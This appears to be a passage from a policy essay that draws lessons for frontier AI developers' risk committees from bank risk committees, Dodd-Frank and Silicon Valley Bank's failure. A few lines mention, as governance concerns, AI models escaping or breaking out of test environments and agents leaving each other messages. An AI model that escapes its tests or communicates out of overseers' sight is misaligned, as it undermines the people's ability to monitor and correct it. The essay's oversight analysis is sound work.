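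The trust already has the power to approve outside reviewers of Risk Reports. If Anthropic extended that power to embedded evaluators, and let only the trust dismiss them, managers would no longer choose the people who evaluate them. OpenAI could give the same job to its Safety and Security Committee.

Embedded evaluators are also insiders. Six people from METR, which also works for OpenAI, can now see much of what Anthropic's risk staff see. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture partly because its evaluators may work for competitors, and METR keeps the six's work separate even from colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR also disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer that vets its own engineers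 should apply the same checks to embedded evaluators, but someone else should decide whether they pass, because the developer could use a failed background check to remove a critic.

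## Bank risk committees: what their record shows

US law has required large banks to have a board risk committee for more than a decade, but researchers have found no sign that banks became safer when the law forced them to create one. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in the year before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Banks whose risk managers had real standing did better in the 2008 financial crisis.

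### What the Dodd-Frank Act required

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the crisis. Section 165(h) required bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, to have a board committee overseeing risk across the whole business if they were listed on a stock exchange and had at least $10 billion in assets. The committee had to include independent directors and at least one person with experience managing risk at large, complex firms.

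The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises the larger banks, also requires their risk committees to have an independent chair, meet at least quarterly and keep records of their decisions. Each bank must also have a chief risk officer, who oversees risk management and reports to both the committee and the chief executive. The EU code for AI developers has no such rules on meetings or expertise.

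Congress loosened the law in 2018. The law now requires risk committees only at banks with at least $50 billion in assets, according to Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023).

### What a committee does in a year

A bank's board usually sets limits on how much risk the bank may take, in a document called a risk appetite statement. The risk committee checks that the bank measures its risks properly and stays within those limits. It reviews policies, reads the chief risk officer's reports and follows up on problems that government examiners have found, but it does not approve individual loans.

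For *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2026), Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues interviewed 19 risk committee chairs at US financial firms in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, often by phone between meetings. On average, they said regulatory matters took up 54% of meeting time. At that rate, a committee that held four three-hour meetings a year would have about five and a half hours left for everything else.

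Stulz and colleagues conclude that bank risk committees actively monitor managers rather than simply approve their proposals. That may be right, but the evidence comes from committee chairs describing their own work. Asked how often they disagreed with management about risk policy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum), the chairs answered 1.7 on average. Disagreement might be rare because managers expect hard questions and bring only sensible proposals, or because the committees are timid.

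The researchers also had two AI models read the bank interviews and judge whether each committee had enough time for new risks. Among the interviews with a clear answer, one model judged that the committee had enough time in 38% and the other in 75%, so this part of the evidence is weak.

### The standing of the chief risk officer

The most encouraging study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), scored the strength of risk management at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. The score reflects how often the board's risk committee met, but also factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer and how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's.

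Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that later collapsed, and they had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, a given bank also tended to have lower risk in years when its score was higher. Because this compares each bank with itself, constant differences between banks can't explain the result.

The 2013 Journal of Finance version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extended the data to cover 1995 to 2010. Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk the following year. Tail risk is usually measured as the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. This measure is useful here because a risk committee exists mainly to prevent very bad outcomes.

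*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and a higher return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Simply having a risk committee was not associated with better share returns. These returns measure how shareholders did, which is not quite the same as how much danger the bank posed to everyone else.

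### Banks that had no choice

Dodd-Frank created a natural experiment, because some large banks already had a risk committee and others had to add one. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used it to separate the effect of having a committee from other differences between banks that choose one and banks that don't. They compared banks above and below the $10 billion threshold, and banks that had to add a committee with those that already had one. According to Stulz and colleagues, neither comparison showed that the requirement reduced risk.

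Stulz and colleagues found that in 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in their sample with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. These banks did not have steadier share prices or fewer bad loans during the crisis than the banks without one, and their return on assets was lower.

They then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018. Banks that created a committee in 2010 or later, when the law required it, showed no fall in risk afterwards. Banks that had created one earlier had lower tail risk, though their share prices were more volatile overall.

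Expertise made the clearest difference among the early adopters. Moving from a committee with no risk experts to one where half the members were experts was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of assets. That is a large fall, since bad loans averaged about 0.5% of assets at banks with committees. But the definition of an expert was broad enough to include a director with an MBA. On committees created after the law, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses and higher profits.

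### Why the findings differ

The studies measure different things. A bank can have a risk committee while its chief risk officer is junior, badly paid and dependent on the chief executive. That bank would score low on Ellul and Yerramilli's measure, but a study that records only whether a committee exists would group it with the best banks.

Careful banks may also choose strong committees, which makes the committees look more effective than they are. Suppose careful banks each lose 2% of their loans in a crisis and reckless banks each lose 6%. Only the careful banks have committees, and the committees have no effect on losses. A researcher would see a gap of four percentage points and might credit the committees. If a law then required the reckless banks to add committees, their losses would stay at 6%.

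The bias can also hide a committee's benefit. Stulz and colleagues found that banks were more likely to choose a committee if they were large and complex or had little capital to absorb losses. These banks face more risk, so a committee could help them considerably and still leave them no safer than a simple lender without one. A board that trusts its risk measurements might also decide to take more risk.

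The evidence that legally required risk committees have no effect is also limited. Most of these committees started work in the fairly calm decade after the financial crisis, when preventing one rare disaster would have barely changed the data. Many of the most complex banks already had committees before the law required them, so the law mostly affected banks that had less need of one. Frontier AI developers are more like the complex banks, because ordinary directors can't easily judge a test of whether a model could help build a weapon.

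A committee might do harm if other directors stop paying attention to risk. Today's General Counsel attributes this theory to Richard Cassin of the FCPA Blog, who noted that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all had separate risk committees and all failed in 2023. Three failures can't prove the theory, since most large banks had such committees by then and most survived. But at Silicon Valley Bank, important warnings seem to have reached the committee and gone no further.

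### What Silicon Valley Bank's committee knew

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the bank's failure. SVB put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low.

Such bonds lose value when rates rise. If a bank buys a ten-year bond paying 2% and market rates go up to 3%, the bond loses about 8.5% of its value. A bank that had bought $100 million of these bonds with $90 million of deposits and $10 million of its own money would have only $1.5 million of its own left. It could still wait for the bonds to pay out in full, unless depositors asked for their money back first.

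SVB measured this danger by estimating how much its value would fall if rates rose. The estimated loss had exceeded the bank's limit on and off since 2017. The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, but the Fed found no evidence that the full board knew. The board's risk appetite statement did not include this measure. Its only interest-rate limit covered short-term income, which the bank tested against a fall in rates.

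In April 2022 SVB responded to the breach by changing its model to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. This reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk. SVB also sold hedges, contracts that would have protected its income as rates rose, because the sale made a profit.

*Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, links board-level practices on risk appetite to better performance and finds an association with tail risk. SVB also had a risk appetite statement, but it omitted the bank's most important risk.

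### Eight months without a chief risk officer

SVB's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down on 29 April 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). The search for a successor lasted until December. In the meantime, a group of senior risk officers, many of them new to the bank, ran the department. During those months SVB dropped its remaining hedges and repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could pay depositors who withdrew their money.

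The vacancy arose because the bank and its supervisors had both concluded that Izurieta lacked the experience for a bank of that size. But when a chief executive removes the head of risk before finding a successor, the risk committee loses its main source of independent information.

On paper, the committee was responsible for hiring, assessing and dismissing the chief risk officer, as Fortune (2023) reported. In practice it had left much of this to the chief executive. A letter to SVB's board from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's banking regulator, dated 31 May 2022 and made public after the failure, listed the weaknesses:

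- The committee had not held private sessions with the chief risk officer.
- It relied heavily on the chief executive to judge that officer's performance.
- It received limited and inconsistent reports, and the board did not press managers for better ones.
- The board lacked members who had managed risk at a large bank.

SVB's risk committee more than doubled its meetings, to 18, according to Banking Dive. SVB would have done very well on that part of Ellul and Yerramilli's score. The directors may have met more often because they were worried, but the extra meetings could not make up for poor information and the lack of a risk chief.

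### What supervisors saw

Supervisors had most of the same information and were also slow to act on it.

| Warning sign | What SVB's directors knew | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the long-term interest-rate limit from 2017 | The risk committee received reports; the full board apparently did not | Noted weaknesses in three yearly examinations, but issued no formal finding until November 2022 |
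| Failed tests of its ability to pay depositors, from July 2022 | Managers did not properly explain the problem to the board until November 2022 | Accepted the bank's view that the 30-day shortfall was merely "operational" |
| No chief risk officer from April 2022 | They knew | Decided not to cite a violation, because the bank was looking for a replacement |
| Weak oversight by the board | Supervisors told them in May 2022 | Drafted an enforcement agreement, but had not delivered it when the bank failed |

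The shortfall in the 30-day test reached about $18 billion at the end of August 2022. In October, managers changed the assumptions again and reduced the amount the bank needed by about $13 billion.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March, and no committee could have done much in the two days after the announcement.

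SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's published list includes about a dozen on computer systems and data, six on the bank's ability to pay depositors and only one on interest-rate risk. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had moved towards management consulting and should concentrate on the core financial risks. The list gives that view some support, since a board can make steady progress on most of 31 findings and still miss the one that causes the bank to fail.

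### The dispute between the two reviews

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement". It also criticised its own supervisors, and partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision that the Fed had adopted from 2018. The Fed was reviewing its own conduct in a hurry, and its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes that work as limited in scope.

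The consulting firm Starling has since conducted a second review. In its first findings, released in September 2026, Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, and that the looser rules did not cause their delay in acting. It blames a long-standing fear among staff of acting before they were certain, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

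Senators have also questioned Starling's independence. In a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they wrote that the firm appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, who designed the looser rules. They added that Michelle Bowman, the Fed official who hired Starling, had voted for those rules. Each review therefore reached a conclusion about the rules that suited the official in charge of it.

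The dispute matters less in judging the risk committee. The strongest evidence about the committee is the May 2022 letter, which supervisors wrote nine months before the failure and therefore without hindsight.

### What AI companies can copy

Private meetings are the easiest practice for an AI company to adopt. Its risk committee should regularly meet the head of safety without the chief executive, and should itself judge the head of safety's performance. Aebi and colleagues' finding about reporting lines also supports this. The meetings cost almost nothing, and an outside auditor can check the minutes to see whether they happened.

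A committee also needs a rule about what to report to the full board. SVB's board might have acted if someone had been required to tell it each time the bank exceeded an important limit. An AI company could require a report to its board whenever a model crosses a danger threshold or escapes from a test environment. Under such a rule, the OpenAI staff who noticed agents leaving each other messages in May 2026 would have had less discretion to decide that the messages were unimportant.

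Risk committees should be especially suspicious of changes to tests. SVB twice made a bad result look better by changing its assumptions, and an AI developer could do the same by rewriting an evaluation that a model had failed. Many AI tests are crude, so developers often have good reasons to rewrite them, but the committee should see the results under both the old and new versions before it accepts a change.

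Dodd-Frank's requirement for an expert is worth copying too, though an AI company's expert should be able to judge whether a safety test is any good. Zico Kolter can do this on OpenAI's committee, while Anthropic's has no AI researcher. The banking studies suggest that expertise helps most when a company wants the advice, so a company that appoints an expert only to satisfy a rule may gain little.

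New rules could also crowd out the committee's main work. If bank committees spend half their time on regulation, an AI committee that has to review compliance with the EU code, two state laws and the White House accord could do the same. Its chair could reserve part of every meeting for risks that none of these rules cover.

### What AI companies lack

Banks and their regulators broadly agree on how to count losses, such as unpaid loans, and investors price a bank's shares every day. A risk committee can ask managers how much the bank would lose if interest rates rose by two points, and check the answer later. Nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that an AI model will help someone cause a catastrophe, so an AI developer's answer may rest on a few tests and the judgement of the people who ran them.

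There are also far too few frontier developers for studies like these. Stulz and colleagues had 61 large banks for their test of the financial crisis and still found no clear effect on risk, while only six companies signed the White House accord. Researchers could count smaller failures, such as models breaking out of tests, as bank researchers count bad loans. But a developer that looked harder for these failures would report more of them, so the most careful company might look the worst.

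Stulz and colleagues judge a bank's risk committee mainly by whether it helps shareholders, who lose their money if the bank fails. But most of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who own no shares in the company that made it, so an AI company's committee could serve its shareholders well and still accept too much risk. OpenAI's committee is an exception because it has a duty to the company's mission.

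Bank examiners can read a committee's minutes, order changes and restrict what the bank does. The San Francisco Fed had about 15 people working full time on SVB by the end of 2022. SVB's supervisors identified the risk committee's failings in writing and gave the board three months to produce a plan, but the bank still failed. The EU's AI Office has some comparable powers. No US regulator routinely examines the risk committees of AI companies, so a committee with the same failings might never receive a written warning.
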